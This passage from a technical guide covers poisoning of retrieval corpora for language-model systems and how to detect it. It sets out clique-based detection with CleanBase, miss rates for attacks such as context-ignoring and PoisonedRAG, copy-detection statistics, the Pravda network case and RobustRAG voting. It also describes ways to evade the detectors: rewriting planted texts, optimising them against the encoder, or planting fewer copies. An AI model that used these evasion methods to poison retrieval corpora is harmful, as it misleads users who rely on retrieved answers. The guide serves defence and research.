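| H, a cake recipe | G (0.62) | F (0.29) |

This gives ten different links. The bread recipe is linked to the camera review because every document gets two neighbours, even when it has little in common with them. A, B and C now form one clique, D, E and F form another, and F, G and H form a third, so all eight documents belong to at least one clique.

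The ten similarities have a mean of 0.707 and a standard deviation of 0.234. The default z of 2.5 would set the threshold at 1.29, which no cosine similarity can reach, so a corpus this small needs a lower z. With z = 0.5, the threshold is 0.82 and four links remain: A–B, A–C, B–C and A–D. CleanBase then flags A, B and C. It does not flag D, which is linked only to A. Connected components, used earlier to group near-duplicates, would have grouped D with the three false stories.

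Jin and colleagues confirmed that the method needs both nearest-neighbour linking and pruning. Without pruning, it flagged 99.5% of the benign documents in the Natural Questions corpus, much as all eight toy documents were in cliques before step 3. When they skipped the nearest-neighbour step and linked every pair above a similarity threshold, the Natural Questions graph had 2.34 billion links, too many to search for cliques. On FiQA, a collection of 57,638 financial documents, linking by threshold flagged about a quarter of the benign documents.

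An operator can simplify the last step by checking only for triangles to decide what to flag, because a document belongs to a clique exactly when two of its neighbours are linked to each other. Jin and colleagues used the Bron–Kerbosch algorithm, which lists the largest cliques, so a reviewer can see each group in full.

Finding the neighbours takes most of the time. The Natural Questions corpus contains about 3.6 trillion pairs of documents, but approximate search indexes avoid comparing them all. On FiQA, CleanBase ran in one minute, PromptGuard in 13 minutes, and DataSentinel in more than ten hours. The latter two detectors use a language model to read each document separately. Jin's published code for CleanBase needs to be adapted to run on a live corpus, because the detection scripts require a separate file of embeddings for the known planted texts.

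### Detection rates for nine attacks

Jin and colleagues planted documents in six public collections and tried nine attacks. Five of these plant explicit orders to the model, and the other four also use text designed to get the document retrieved. The false-negative rate is the share of planted documents that a check misses:

| Attack | What each planted document contains | Missed on Natural Questions | Missed on HotpotQA | Average of six collections |
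|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | An order to give the chosen answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Context ignoring | The order, after a command to ignore earlier instructions | 1.2% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Fake completion | The order, after a claim that the task is finished | 1.6% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Combined | The order with both additions | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mixed | One of the previous three, chosen at random | 4.6% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
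| PoisonedRAG, black-box | The question and a text supporting the answer | 9.6% | 1.0% | 5.7% |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | An optimised string and a text supporting the answer | 72.6% | 23.8% | 34.2% |
| GASLITEing | A fixed message and a string optimised to match many questions | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Phantom | Strings that get the document retrieved when a trigger appears in the question | 19.9% | 4.4% | 16.5% |

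The low rates at the top of the table are less impressive because those attacks reuse templates. The naive attack fills in one template, so its documents for a given question are identical and an exact hash would catch them. The next four attacks use a few templates that the researchers wrote.

PoisonedRAG is the better test for coordinated injection because its texts look like ordinary statements of fact. DataSentinel, which is designed to detect instructions, missed 98.4% of the black-box texts on average. CleanBase is less effective against the white-box version, in which an optimised string replaces the question. The attacker optimises each string separately, so the strings can match the question while differing from each other.

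Removing the flagged documents cut the black-box attack's success rate on HotpotQA from 97% to 6%. Some of the remaining successes were probably not caused by planted text. In the naive-attack test on the same collection, 3% of answers still matched the attacker's after the clean-up, even though no planted document reached the model. The white-box attack's success rate on Natural Questions fell only from 91% to 73%.

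These results depend heavily on the encoder and the similarity measure. With Contriever-msmarco, CleanBase missed 9.6% of the black-box PoisonedRAG texts on Natural Questions. It missed 41.6% with plain Contriever and 92.6% with ANCE. Using the dot product instead of cosine similarity raised the miss rate to 91.4%. An operator should test the retrieval system's existing encoder on planted documents before relying on it for detection.

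Linking two documents only if each is among the other's ten nearest lowers the false-positive rate on Natural Questions from 1.8% to 1.5%. But this rule misses about 20% of the naive attack's documents and, averaged over the six collections, 44.6% of Phantom's.

### Attacks designed to avoid cliques

An attacker who knows how CleanBase works can make the planted documents less alike. Jin and colleagues tested this in two ways. For the black-box version, GPT-4o-mini rewrote the PoisonedRAG texts for each question to keep their meaning but differ from each other as much as possible. For the white-box version, the attacker had the detector's encoder and optimised the texts to stay close to the question while moving apart from each other. Llama 2 answered the questions:

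| Adapted attack | Collection | Planted documents missed | Attack success rate (ASR), no defence | ASR with CleanBase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten by GPT-4o-mini | Natural Questions | 41.4% | 87% | 52% |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o-mini | HotpotQA | 10.0% | 94% | 23% |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o-mini | Average of six | 20.3% | 46.8% | 20.0% |
| Optimised against the encoder | Natural Questions | 100% | 60% | 57% |
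| Optimised against the encoder | HotpotQA | 100% | 77% | 77% |
| Optimised against the encoder | Average of six | 96.1% | 38.7% | 37.3% |

Rewriting takes little skill and quadruples the miss rate on Natural Questions. The optimised attack makes CleanBase almost useless, but the attacker needs to know which encoder the detector uses. An operator could keep the encoder secret or choose an unusual one, although the ANCE results show that an unusual encoder may also miss ordinary attacks.

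The other way to evade CleanBase is to plant fewer documents. One or two documents can't form a clique of three, so CleanBase can't flag them unless they link to other documents. On FiQA, with no defence, planting two black-box texts per question instead of five lowered the attack success rate from 42% to 29%, and adding CleanBase did not reduce it further. Jin and colleagues argue that evasion generally makes attacks less successful.

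### What the error bounds assume

Jin and colleagues also derive upper limits on both error rates, for the version of CleanBase in which two linked documents must each be among the other's k nearest. Let p be the chance that the similarity of two documents exceeds the threshold τ when they were not planted for the same question. Let N be the total number of documents and M the number of planted ones, and let λ = Mp. Leaving out some very small terms, the limit on the false-positive rate is:

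1 − (1 − p)^(k(k−1)/2) + e^λ (k − 1)λ + C(N − 1, k) p^k

C(N − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from N − 1. The part before the first plus sign is the chance that at least two of a document's k neighbours are similar enough to be linked. The middle part covers benign documents that link to planted ones, and the last covers documents with k or more neighbours above the threshold.

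The limit is useful only if p is tiny. Jin and colleagues point out that p is below 0.01 if similarities follow a normal distribution and z is 2.5. But with p = 0.01, k = 10 and 500 planted documents, the middle part of the limit alone is about 6,700, which makes the limit uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. On Natural Questions, the limit falls to about 1% when p is one in a million. The real p may well be that low, because CleanBase sets τ from the similarities of nearest neighbours, which are far higher than those of random pairs.

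A more serious problem is that the proof treats similarities as independent draws from the same distribution. They aren't independent because, by the inequality for planted passages, two documents that each have a similarity of 0.95 to a third must have a similarity of at least 0.81 to each other. Triangles of similar documents are therefore much more common than independent draws would produce. The pairs don't all follow one distribution either, since two encyclopedia entries on small villages resemble each other more than either resembles an article on enzymes. The version of CleanBase that the proof covers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the benign Natural Questions documents, so either p is above one in a million there or, more plausibly, the assumptions fail.

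The limit on the false-negative rate has a simpler form if unrelated documents do not crowd planted ones out of the nearest-neighbour lists:

false-negative rate ≤ 1 − q³

q is the chance that two documents planted for the same question have a similarity above τ, and it is cubed because the smallest clique has three links. The limit is 27% at q = 0.9 and 88% at q = 0.5. The formula applies only when at least three documents are planted per question. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee CleanBase will detect an attack, since the attacker controls both q and the number of documents.

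### Why most flagged documents are benign

Suppose a detector catches all 500 documents planted in the Natural Questions corpus and wrongly flags only 0.5% of the 2.68 million benign ones. It flags 13,400 benign documents, so the planted share of all flagged documents is:

500 / (500 + 13,400) = 3.6%

CleanBase's measured false-positive rate on that corpus is 1.8%, so the real share is lower. This table applies the reported error rates for black-box PoisonedRAG, with five documents planted for each of 100 questions:

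| Collection | Benign documents | Benign flagged | Planted flagged, of 500 | Planted share of flagged documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 5,183 | 5 | 500 | 99% |
| ArguAna | 8,674 | 95 | 470 | 83% |
| FiQA | 57,638 | 461 | 478 | 51% |
| Natural Questions | 2.68 million | 48,000 | 452 | 0.9% |
| HotpotQA | 5.23 million | 209,000 | 495 | 0.2% |
| FEVER | 5.42 million | 184,000 | 435 | 0.2% |

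A flagged document in SciFact is almost certainly planted, but only about one in 424 flagged documents in HotpotQA is. This is mostly because 500 planted documents make up 9% of the SciFact corpus and about 0.01% of HotpotQA. The false-positive rate is also higher in the three large collections, which all come from Wikipedia. The rate across all documents is 3.3%. Jin and colleagues report an average below 2%, which gives SciFact's five thousand documents the same weight as FEVER's five million.

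Reviewing every flagged document in Natural Questions at one minute each would take about 810 hours, or 20 working weeks. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.017%, roughly a hundredth of the measured rate, for half of the flagged documents to be planted. Raising z reduces false alarms but misses more planted documents, starting with rewritten copies, because their links are weaker than those between near-duplicates.

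Similarity alone isn't enough to identify a coordinated attack. *Consistency Is the Attack Surface* (2026) points out that an attack can look the same as a dense group of passages on some other topic. Its method gives more weight to pairs that match the user's question, which is possible only after retrieval.

### Whether removing the false positives does harm

Jin and colleagues remove every flagged document automatically and argue that this does little harm, because other documents contain the same information. They tested each cleaned corpus with up to 500 ordinary questions. On average, the share of questions for which the system retrieved at least one correct source fell from 66.0% to 65.7%. The share didn't change on Natural Questions and fell most on FEVER, by 1.4 percentage points.

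This shows that typical questions are safe, but few of them depend on the removed documents. A second test therefore used questions written from documents that CleanBase, PromptGuard or DataSentinel had wrongly flagged. On HotpotQA, PromptGuard had wrongly flagged 57.5% of the benign documents and CleanBase 4.0%, so at most about 7% of the questions could concern a document that CleanBase had removed.

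The share of HotpotQA questions for which the system retrieved the source document fell by 6.4 points, from 96.4% to 90.0%. The system can't retrieve a document that CleanBase has removed, and losing the source for every question about a removed document would produce a drop of about this size. The average drop is small because far more of the questions were about documents that CleanBase had kept.

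The claim about redundancy then depends on the quality of the answers, which hardly changed. On HotpotQA, the score fell from 83.3 to 82.7. But the score is the cosine similarity between the system's answer and a reference answer, which doesn't reliably separate right answers from wrong ones. PromptGuard removed so much of Natural Questions that the system found the source for only 1.4% of the questions, yet the score fell only from 83.7 to 73.7. "The phone came out on 31 March 2016" and "The phone came out on 15 April 2015" would probably score as a close match despite the different dates.

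Redundancy can also work against CleanBase, which removes every member of a clique and so tends to delete all the copies of a text together. If 96 newspapers reprint the agency's report D, their copies have similarities near 1, and CleanBase would probably remove all of them along with D. A single false story on a gadget blog would survive. An attacker could also get D removed deliberately by planting two close copies of it.

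An operator can avoid much of this damage by leaving a clique's documents in place until someone has investigated the group. Reviewers then spend time on the many false positives, but users don't lose those sources.

### A scanner that discounts large groups

*Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source scanner, developed mainly at Cisco, that looks for hubs, which are documents that appear in the results for an unusually large share of unrelated queries. The scanner runs thousands of sample queries, counts how often each document appears in the top 20 results, and calculates how far that count is above the median. Other checks adjust the score, for example by measuring the range of topics among the queries that return the document.

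One of these checks looks for duplicates by grouping documents that have the same text hash or nearly the same embedding, then adjusts their scores according to the size of the group. Attackers may plant several near-identical hubs, so belonging to a group can be a sign of an attack. But the check gives less weight to large groups because they often consist of templated pages. Habler and colleagues tested the whole scanner and some of its parts, but did not report a separate test of the duplicate check.

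CleanBase does not apply this discount to large groups, so it can flag a thousand pages built from one template as readily as five planted passages. This helps explain why it flags so many Wikipedia articles. The discount should reduce those false alarms, but, like the rule of ignoring very common shingles, it could also hide a large campaign such as the Pravda network's. An attacker who knew the rule could add copies until the group was large enough to qualify, whereas an attacker trying to evade CleanBase would plant only two.

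The rest of the scanner is unlikely to catch a campaign aimed at a single question, because the campaign's documents, like the PoisonedRAG passages, rarely turn up for other questions and so aren't hubs. Habler and colleagues found a similar weakness when they planted ten hubs that each targeted one topic, alongside 15 harmless documents that were popular across topics. In a general scan, none of the planted hubs scored in the top ten. A scan using only queries about the targeted topic found all of them, but the operator has to know which topic to scan.

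To limit the work of reviewing, the operator can set an alert budget, a fixed share of the corpus to inspect, and review only the documents the scanner scores highest. In tests on two image collections of about 5,000 items, reviewing the top 0.2% found nine of ten planted hubs, and reviewing the top 0.4% found all ten. In a clean sample of one million web passages from MS-MARCO, the top 0.1% was 1,000 passages, all with scores below 10. Planted hubs scored between 13 and 17 in the image tests, but those collections were much smaller, so the gap may differ in a large corpus.

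The same budget on Natural Questions would limit a CleanBase review to about 2,700 documents. It is hard to decide which cliques to review first. Sorting them by similarity would put exact reprints and templates, whose similarities are near 1, ahead of rewritten copies. Sorting them by size, in either direction, has the same problems as the hubness scanner's discount.

Once a reviewer has a document to inspect, *Your Model's Memory Has Been Compromised* (Chang, Habler and Narajala) recommends scanning it for malicious content. That will help if the document contains hidden instructions, but Passage A contains only a false date in an otherwise ordinary paragraph, so the scan would probably clear it.

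## Telling a coordinated campaign from ordinary repetition

Most groups found by a search for near-duplicates or rewritten copies are harmless. In the made-up list of exact duplicates, the news agency's report D appeared on 96 domains and the gadget blog's false story A on 14. Either group could come from one party posting through many sites, or from many publishers reusing one text. An operator has to find out which happened, and can seldom do so from the wording alone.

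### Innocent reasons for repetition

| Explanation | What the copies look like | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| News agency copy | Almost the same text on many news sites within hours | The agency's own version, with an earlier time |
| Press release | The same quotations and product details under different headlines | The release on the company's site |
| Licensed syndication | A full article with the original author's name | A credit, or a tag in the page that names the original address |
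| Quotation | A short shared run of words in otherwise different texts | Quotation marks and a source that contains the words |
| Template | The same sentences with different names or numbers | Different content once the program ignores the shared sentences |
| Mirror | A whole site repeated, including old dates and links | Matches on many unrelated pages of the same two sites |
| Share button | The same headline and link from many accounts | A button on the original page that produces this text |
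| Independent reports of one event | The same facts in different words | Witnesses, photographs or figures that appear in only one report |

Pacheco and colleagues point out in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2020) that share buttons lead unconnected people to post identical text.

In most of these cases, the copy points to the original, so the operator can look for it. If B credits the news agency, the agency's own site should have the story, preferably with a signature. A credit to an original that can't be found is more suspicious than no credit, because many honest sites copy without crediting the source.

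Independent reports are the hardest to recognise because rewritten copies also contain the same facts in different words. But reporters who worked separately usually disagree about something. Five accounts of a factory fire with injury counts of 11, 12 or 14 are more likely to be independent than five that all give 12 and misspell the owner's name the same way.

### Order and speed of publication

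The fetch time in an ingestion record shows only that a page existed by then. If the crawler visits a news agency every hour and a gadget blog once a week, it will usually find the agency's version first, regardless of which was published first. The date printed on a page doesn't prove the order either, but public web archives and time stamps in news feeds give a partial check.

News agency copy tends to appear in a burst, as customers' systems import it. Fourteen sites that publish the same story within a minute probably also use an automatic feed, which explains how the text spread but not why. The order in which sites publish is more informative across many stories. *Tracking the Takes and Trajectories of English-Language News Narratives* (2025) applied the NETINF algorithm to about 40,000 stories that spread mainly through unreliable or mixed-reliability sites. NETINF uses publication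 order to infer which sites tend to follow which. The researchers then grouped the sites in the resulting network.

One group consisted of 338 sites that appeared to cover local news, with names such as southindynews.com and northalaskanews.com. A single company, Metric Media, owned and operated all of them and filled them with algorithmically generated content. Another group contained 334 international sites, and its top story was about company profits. Because the two groups were almost the same size, the researchers could not have used size to tell which one had a single owner.

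An operator who counts sources should treat the 338 sites as one publisher, whether or not anyone meant to mislead readers. Common ownership isn't wrongdoing, and newspaper chains openly own many local titles.

### Traces of a common operator

Sites with different names and different texts can still share equipment, software or accounts:

| Shared feature | Why it suggests one operator | Innocent cause |
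|---|---|---|
| IP address | One server delivers both sites | Cheap hosting companies put many customers on one address |
| Registration within minutes | One person or script bought the domains | A company buying variants of its own name |
| Page template | One developer built both sites | A template on general sale |
| Analytics code | Visitor counts from both sites go to one account | A copied page that still contains the original's code |
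| Favicon, the small icon in a browser tab | One developer reused the file | The default icon of a publishing program |
| List of upstream sources | One program imports the same feeds | Two sites that cover the same region |

The weight of a match depends on how rare the feature is. If one site uses a template that 10% of all sites use, finding it on a second site raises the odds of a shared operator by a factor of at most 10. If only one site in 100,000 uses it, the factor can be as high as 100,000. Multiplying the factors for features that usually come together, such as a template and its favicon, overstates the evidence, because the second adds little to the first.

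### How investigators connected the Pravda sites

VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, started with a single site, pravda-fr.com. According to the agency's *Portal Kombat* (2024), four sister sites for other Western countries shared its IP address in Russia, HTML structure, design and outgoing links. Four of the five domains were registered on 24 June 2023, and the fifth site had published its first article the day before.

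The Pravda sites' design resembled that of 41 sites named after Ukrainian towns, such as kherson-news.ru. Those sites had the same favicon as the Pravda sites, and their IP addresses all began with 178.21.15. To find where pravda-fr.com was actually hosted, the investigators requested it from the 255 possible addresses in that range and found it at one of them. The IP addresses then led them to 147 older sites, the first from 2013, which brought the total to 193.

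The address range alone would be weak evidence because it belongs to a commercial provider, Reg.ru. The evidence for a link is the combination of address, favicon, design and content. VIGINUM expressed high confidence that the Pravda and Ukrainian-town sites belonged to one infrastructure.

The second part of VIGINUM's report concerns the people behind the sites. Archived copies of the older sites showed the logo of TigerWeb, a web developer in Simferopol, Crimea, next to the Russian words for "development and technical support". Even older copies showed an email address belonging to the company's head, Yevgeny Shevchenko. Registration records were consistent with a single automated operator, with 25 domains registered less than three minutes apart on 2 December 2013 and 30 within a few minutes on 29 November 2018. The live sites no longer show the logo or Shevchenko's address, so that evidence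 survives only in archived copies.

DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025) confirmed the connection. DFRLab found the TigerWeb logo on archived pages of crimea-news.com and sochi-news.com. It also found a review on a Russian ratings site, in the name of crimea-news.com, by a customer who had ordered a Crimean news aggregator from TigerWeb.

The review, if genuine, supports VIGINUM's hypothesis that TigerWeb works for a client, whom VIGINUM had not identified. VIGINUM also noted similarities with Inforos, which the United States attributes to Russian military intelligence, but could not confirm a direct link. The Czech news site Centrum.cz describes Shevchenko as the network's founder and operator and reports that the EU sanctioned him in July 2025. The evidence that TigerWeb built and maintained the sites is strong. It is still uncertain who paid for them,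 but a corpus operator can group the sites without knowing this.

#### Where the articles come from

The Pravda sites displayed the source below each article they republished. Katharina Bews, a data journalist at the German broadcaster NDR, analysed hundreds of thousands of articles on the German version and found that 80% of its sources were public Telegram channels, according to Centrum.cz. Some belonged to Russian state media such as RT, and others had names like "Lame Duck".

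If 50 of the network's sites carry the same Telegram post, they share one upstream source. If one article draws on TASS and another on an unconnected blogger, they have two upstream sources, even though the same operator runs both pages and chose both texts. The operator and the upstream source are therefore worth recording separately.

Volume is a less stable signal. The five Pravda sites published 152,464 articles between 23 June and 19 September 2023, or about 340 per site per day. The German site published more than 800,000 articles in three years, an average of about 730 per day, but NDR counted only about 100 per day in June 2026. An alarm set at several hundred articles a day would have stopped triggering while the site was still publishing.

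### Shared errors as evidence of copying

The network's automatic translation also left traces. In a French article copied from TASS, it rendered the name of Catherine Colonna, then foreign minister, as "The Column", because her surname resembles the French word for column. Two sites that share this error, unlike two that both get her name right, almost certainly have a text or a translation program in common.

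Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, expressed this reasoning as a formula. They compare sources that each give a value for the same set of facts, such as the release dates of many phones. Let ε be the chance that a source working alone gives a false value, n the number of possible false values for each fact, and c the chance that a copier took a given value from the other source. With ε = 0.2, n = 100 and c = 0.8, the probabilities for a single fact are:

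| The two sources give | If they are independent | If one copies from the other | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same true value | (1 − ε)² = 0.64 | c(1 − ε) + (1 − c)(1 − ε)² = 0.768 | 1.2 |
| The same false value | ε²/n = 0.0004 | cε + (1 − c)ε²/n = 0.16008 | 400.2 |
| Different values | 0.3596 | (1 − c) × 0.3596 = 0.0719 | 0.2 |

A shared false value thus favours copying by about 400 to 1 and a shared true value by only 1.2 to 1. Accurate sources agree on the truth anyway, but they rarely pick the same error out of a hundred. For several facts, the ratios multiply:

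odds of copying = prior odds × 1.2^(shared truths) × 400.2^(shared errors) × 0.2^(disagreements)

Suppose that one pair of sites in 1,000 involves copying. Ten shared true claims raise the probability that a pair involves copying only from 0.1% to 0.6%. One shared error raises it to 29%, as much as 33 shared true claims would, and two shared errors raise it to 99.4%.

If the prior is this low, a single false date shared by A and B is therefore not enough to establish copying. The operator needs other errors that both sites share, or the evidence from wording and infrastructure.

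The figure of 400 also assumes that all errors are equally likely. Dong and colleagues point out that outdated values and near misses are more common than other errors, and they describe an adjustment. For one particular false value, the ratio becomes:

c / (εp) + 1 − c

Here p is the share of all wrong answers that give this value. Many people might date the iPhone SE to 21 March 2016 by honest mistake, because Apple announced it that day. If half of all wrong answers gave that date, sharing it would favour copying by only 8.2 to 1. A wrong date that nobody has a reason to give, such as 15 April 2015, is much stronger evidence of copying.

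### Why the test needs some known errors

The formula treats true and false values differently, so someone has to know which are which. Dong and colleagues illustrate the problem with the employers of five computer scientists, in abbreviated form:

| Researcher | Correct employer | Sources that give it | Wrong answers, with their sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | 1, 3 and 4 | Berkeley (2), MS (5) |
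| DeWitt | MSR | 1 and 2 | UWisc (3, 4 and 5) |
| Bernstein | MSR | All five | None |
| Carey | UCI | 1 | AT&T (2), BEA (3, 4 and 5) |
| Halevy | Google | 1 and 2 | UW (3, 4 and 5) |

In this example, source 1 is right about all five researchers, while sources 4 and 5 copied from source 3 and made a mistake while copying. A majority vote gets three of the five researchers wrong.

Checked against the correct answers, sources 3 and 4 share two true answers and three errors. Multiplying the ratios above gives a combined ratio of about 92 million, which favours copying. Sources 1 and 2 share three true answers and disagree on two, so their combined ratio is 0.07, which is evidence against copying.

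Now suppose the program takes the majority's answers as true. Sources 3 and 4 then appear to share five correct answers, and the evidence for copying between them falls to 2.5 to 1. Sources 1 and 2 appear to share two wrong answers, so the evidence for copying between them rises to about 7,700 to 1. A large enough set of copies therefore escapes detection and makes the independent sources look like the copiers.

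Dong and colleagues avoid this by considering copying from the start. Their program starts by treating each value as possibly true or false. It then estimates which sources copy, gives them less weight, chooses the best-supported values, and repeats these steps until the choices stop changing. In the example, it finds four of the five employers. A version that also estimates each source's accuracy finds all five.

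For a retrieval corpus, starting with facts that a person has checked against primary documents is safer. The program must also extract values from prose before it can compare them. If it misreads two pages in the same way, it will record a shared error that neither page contains.

### Honest sources misled by the same original

Two sources can score high even if neither copied from the other. Dong and colleagues call two sources dependent if they derive the same part of their data from a common source, directly or through others, and their formula can give such pairs a high probability. For example, two magazines that trust the same mistaken press release will share its errors without knowing of each other.

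Careful publishers also repeat false reports. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues) lists several that spread across many sources, including a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a "second bankruptcy" of United Airlines. A test for shared errors would flag every outlet that repeated these reports.

The formula compares copying only with complete independence. If both sources trusted the same original, the shared error would be about as likely as if one had copied the other, so it barely helps distinguish these two explanations. A shared error also can't distinguish coordination from carelessness. "The Column" could appear on two unrelated sites if both ran the same TASS report through the same translation program.

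Corrections give better evidence about intent. When a press release or agency report turns out to be wrong, honest publishers often correct or remove their copies, and the changed hashes show when they did. Sites that keep repeating the claim after the original has disappeared deserve a closer look, although many are just unattended. Intent doesn't affect the source count, so the two magazines count as one source either way.

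### Patterns across many accounts and sites

A campaign can avoid shared errors and vary its wording but still promote the same things again and again. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* describes a general way to find accounts that do this:

1. Choose a type of trace, such as links, hashtags or images, and extract it from every account's posts.
2. Connect each account to the items it used.
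3. Link accounts by the similarity of their items, usually giving more weight to rare ones.
4. Keep the strongest links and extract the groups that remain.

An operator of a retrieval corpus could replace accounts with domains, and items with upstream sources or passage hashes. Pacheco and colleagues tried the method on five influence campaigns, in settings including US elections, the Hong Kong protests and cryptocurrency trading. They measured precision by checking accounts by hand and gave no single error rate. The method finds groups that probably coordinate but doesn't establish their intent.

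Later researchers still rely on people for the last step. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) compared accounts by five kinds of trace, but only reposts and vocabulary still linked any accounts after pruning. The researchers then examined each group of linked accounts by hand and found, among other things, text templates that several accounts had posted.

Very active accounts cause false matches because they share many popular items by chance. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, correct for this by comparing each pair of accounts with 100,000 simulated pairs that are equally active but choose items at random in proportion to their popularity. If β simulated pairs are at least as similar as the real pair, then:

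p = (1 + β) / (1 + 100,000)

A small p means that activity and popularity don't explain the similarity. In data on a Cuban campaign, two pairs of accounts each had a similarity of about 0.74. p was below 0.01 for the less active pair but above 0.9 for the more active pair, whose similarity was lower than chance would usually produce. A fixed similarity threshold would have treated both pairs alike.

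Silva and colleagues tested the method on nine campaigns that platforms had identified. They measured how often it ranked a campaign account as more suspicious than an ordinary one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best version averaged about 0.75, but its scores ranged from 1.0 for a Venezuelan campaign to 0.34, worse than chance, for an Iranian one. Only about half of the 9,822 campaign accounts had shared enough items to be included in the test.

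In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) examined how closely in time accounts acted on the same items in 26 campaigns. They found unusually dense groups in nearly all the data, whether or not those groups were the campaign. When they combined seven types of action, the groups their main method selected had a median precision of between 4% and 22%, depending on how they defined chance. Most accounts in those groups were therefore ordinary users, even though they had given the method the true number of campaign accounts. They also cite a study in which adding ordinary accounts for comparison removed the evidence for an earlier claim of coordination between states.

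Their theory also shows why small campaigns are hard to find. Let k accounts out of n coordinate, and let the signal strength be the average of −ln p − 1 over all pairs in the group, with p now measuring how surprising a pair's timing is. For small groups, no test is reliable below the first of these limits, and the fast tests they analyse need a signal above the second:

lower limit = √(2 ln(n/k) / (k − 1))

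limit for fast tests = √n / (k − 1)

Detecting a group of 100 among 10,000 accounts requires a signal of at least 0.3 with any test and at least 1.0 with a fast one. For a group of eight, these limits rise to 1.4 and 14. The average signal in the 26 campaigns was between 0.4 and 3.4, again depending on the definition of chance. The limits assume the pairs are statistically independent, which is only roughly true, but the limits for the two group sizes are far apart. The method is therefore better suited to detecting networks of a hundred sites than eight pages planted for one question.

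### Reducing eight pages to two sources

For a group of eight pages, an operator can trace each one. Suppose that eight pages report that a phone maker has recalled a charger, and nobody yet knows whether this is true. A made-up investigation might find:

| Page | Evidence about its origin | Original source |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Gadget blog | Earliest version in web archives | Blog |
| 2. Second blog | Near-duplicate of page 1, with the same analytics code | Blog |
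| 3. Forum post | Different wording, but links to page 1 | Blog |
| 4. Spanish news site | A translation that repeats page 1's wrong model number | Blog |
| 5. Shopping site | Reprints page 2 | Blog |
| 6. Another shopping site | Reprints page 2, on a domain registered four minutes after page 5's | Blog |
| 7. Local newspaper | Its own interview with a shopkeeper, and the right model number | Newspaper |
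| 8. Radio station | Quotes and credits page 7 | Newspaper |

Three other pages contradict the claim of a recall: the maker's statement, a regulator's list of recalls and a magazine's own inquiry. Eight pages support the claim, but they come from only two original sources, fewer than the three against it.

Dong and colleagues give copies partial credit because a copier may have verified what it copied. A page that copies from one other page counts as 1 − c. The eight pages include six copies, so their total is:

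2 + 6(1 − c)

If nobody checks copied text, c is 1 and the total is 2. If c is 0.8, the total is 3.2. A c of 1 is sensible for sites that import text automatically, and a lower value is sensible for newspapers whose editors sometimes phone to check agency copy before printing it.

When the operator knows only the probability P that each pair of pages is dependent, Dong and colleagues go through the pages in order and multiply each page's vote by 1 − cP for every earlier page. With c = 0.8 and P = 0.99 within each group and 0 between the groups, the eight pages count as about 2.5 sources.

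This shortcut discounts large groups too heavily because it reduces a page's weight once for every other copy, even if the page copied only once. The 96 sites that carry the agency's report would count as 1.26 sources. If the operator knows that 95 of them copied directly from the agency, they count as 1 + 95 × 0.2, or 20. Neither number is obviously right, since nobody has measured how often editors check agency copy.

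A count of two against three doesn't settle whether the maker recalled the charger, because the maker may have reasons to deny a recall and the shopkeeper may have seen the returned chargers.

### Responses to a flagged group

The operator can respond in several ways, with different costs if the group turns out to be innocent:

| Response | What it does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Count as one | Gives each original source one vote, however many pages repeat it | Loses any checking that the copiers did |
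| Lower the rank | Makes the pages less likely to reach the model | Also pushes down accurate reports that many sites reprint |
| Label | Tells the model or the reader that the pages share an origin | Works only if the model or reader acts on the label |
| Hold for review | Keeps the pages out of answers until a person has checked them | Delays urgent news and takes staff time |
| Remove | Deletes the pages from the index | Makes mistakes hard to notice |

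Counting the group as one source is the best default. The operator needs evidence of a common origin but not of bad intent, and if the operator is wrong, users still have at least one copy. The program should keep links to the other copies.

The right size for a rank penalty is hard to choose. In the iPhone example, subtracting 0.05 from the scores of A, B and C would leave A and B at 0.86, still above D at 0.84. Subtracting 0.10 would put all three below D and E. But the same penalty on D, which has far more copies than A, would lower it to 0.74. A penalty also does little in a data void, where the system has nothing better to retrieve.

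Withholding the recall pages during review would be a serious mistake if the charger did catch fire. Labeling them instead, for example with "six of these pages derive from one blog", keeps the warning available during the review, but a wrong label could harm an honest publisher.

Removing texts from the index requires the strongest evidence, either of a hidden common operator, as with the Pravda sites, or of deliberate fabrication. Even then, the index's maintainers should keep the removed texts and their provenance records outside the index, so that a reviewer can restore a page removed by mistake and the duplicate search can detect new copies on other domains.

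## Checking the passages retrieved for one question

Tracing eight pages to two sources can take an investigator hours, but a user who asks about the charger recall expects an answer within seconds. A program can run a faster check after the system retrieves its passages and before the model reads them. Five passages form only ten pairs, so comparing them all takes almost no time. The program also has the user's question, so it can ignore similarities unrelated to that question. If the system fetches pages from the live web as it answers, it cannot compare them any earlier.

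By the time passages have been retrieved for a question, planted ones may already be in the majority. *Consistency Is the Attack Surface* measured how often this happens in four runs of 1,000 Natural Questions queries each. For each question, the researchers planted three passages that a language model had written to support the same false answer in different words. All three reached the top five, making up a majority, for 52.9% of the questions, and at least one did for 94.1%.

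### Voting among passages

One way to limit the damage from a bad passage is to let the passages vote. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, propose a method called RobustRAG that does this in three steps:

1. Split the passages into separate groups, for example one passage per group, and ask the model the question once for each group.
2. Extract the keywords from each answer and count how many answers contain each one.
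3. Give the model the keywords with high counts, without the passages, and ask for a final answer.

A planted passage can affect only the answer from its own group, so it can add at most one vote to any keyword. This limit lets Xiang and colleagues prove that some answers will stay correct whatever the attacker writes. In their main tests, where one passage in ten may be planted, they could give this guarantee for 38% of the questions in RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news. When there was no attack, accuracy was 71% with the defense and 69% without it.

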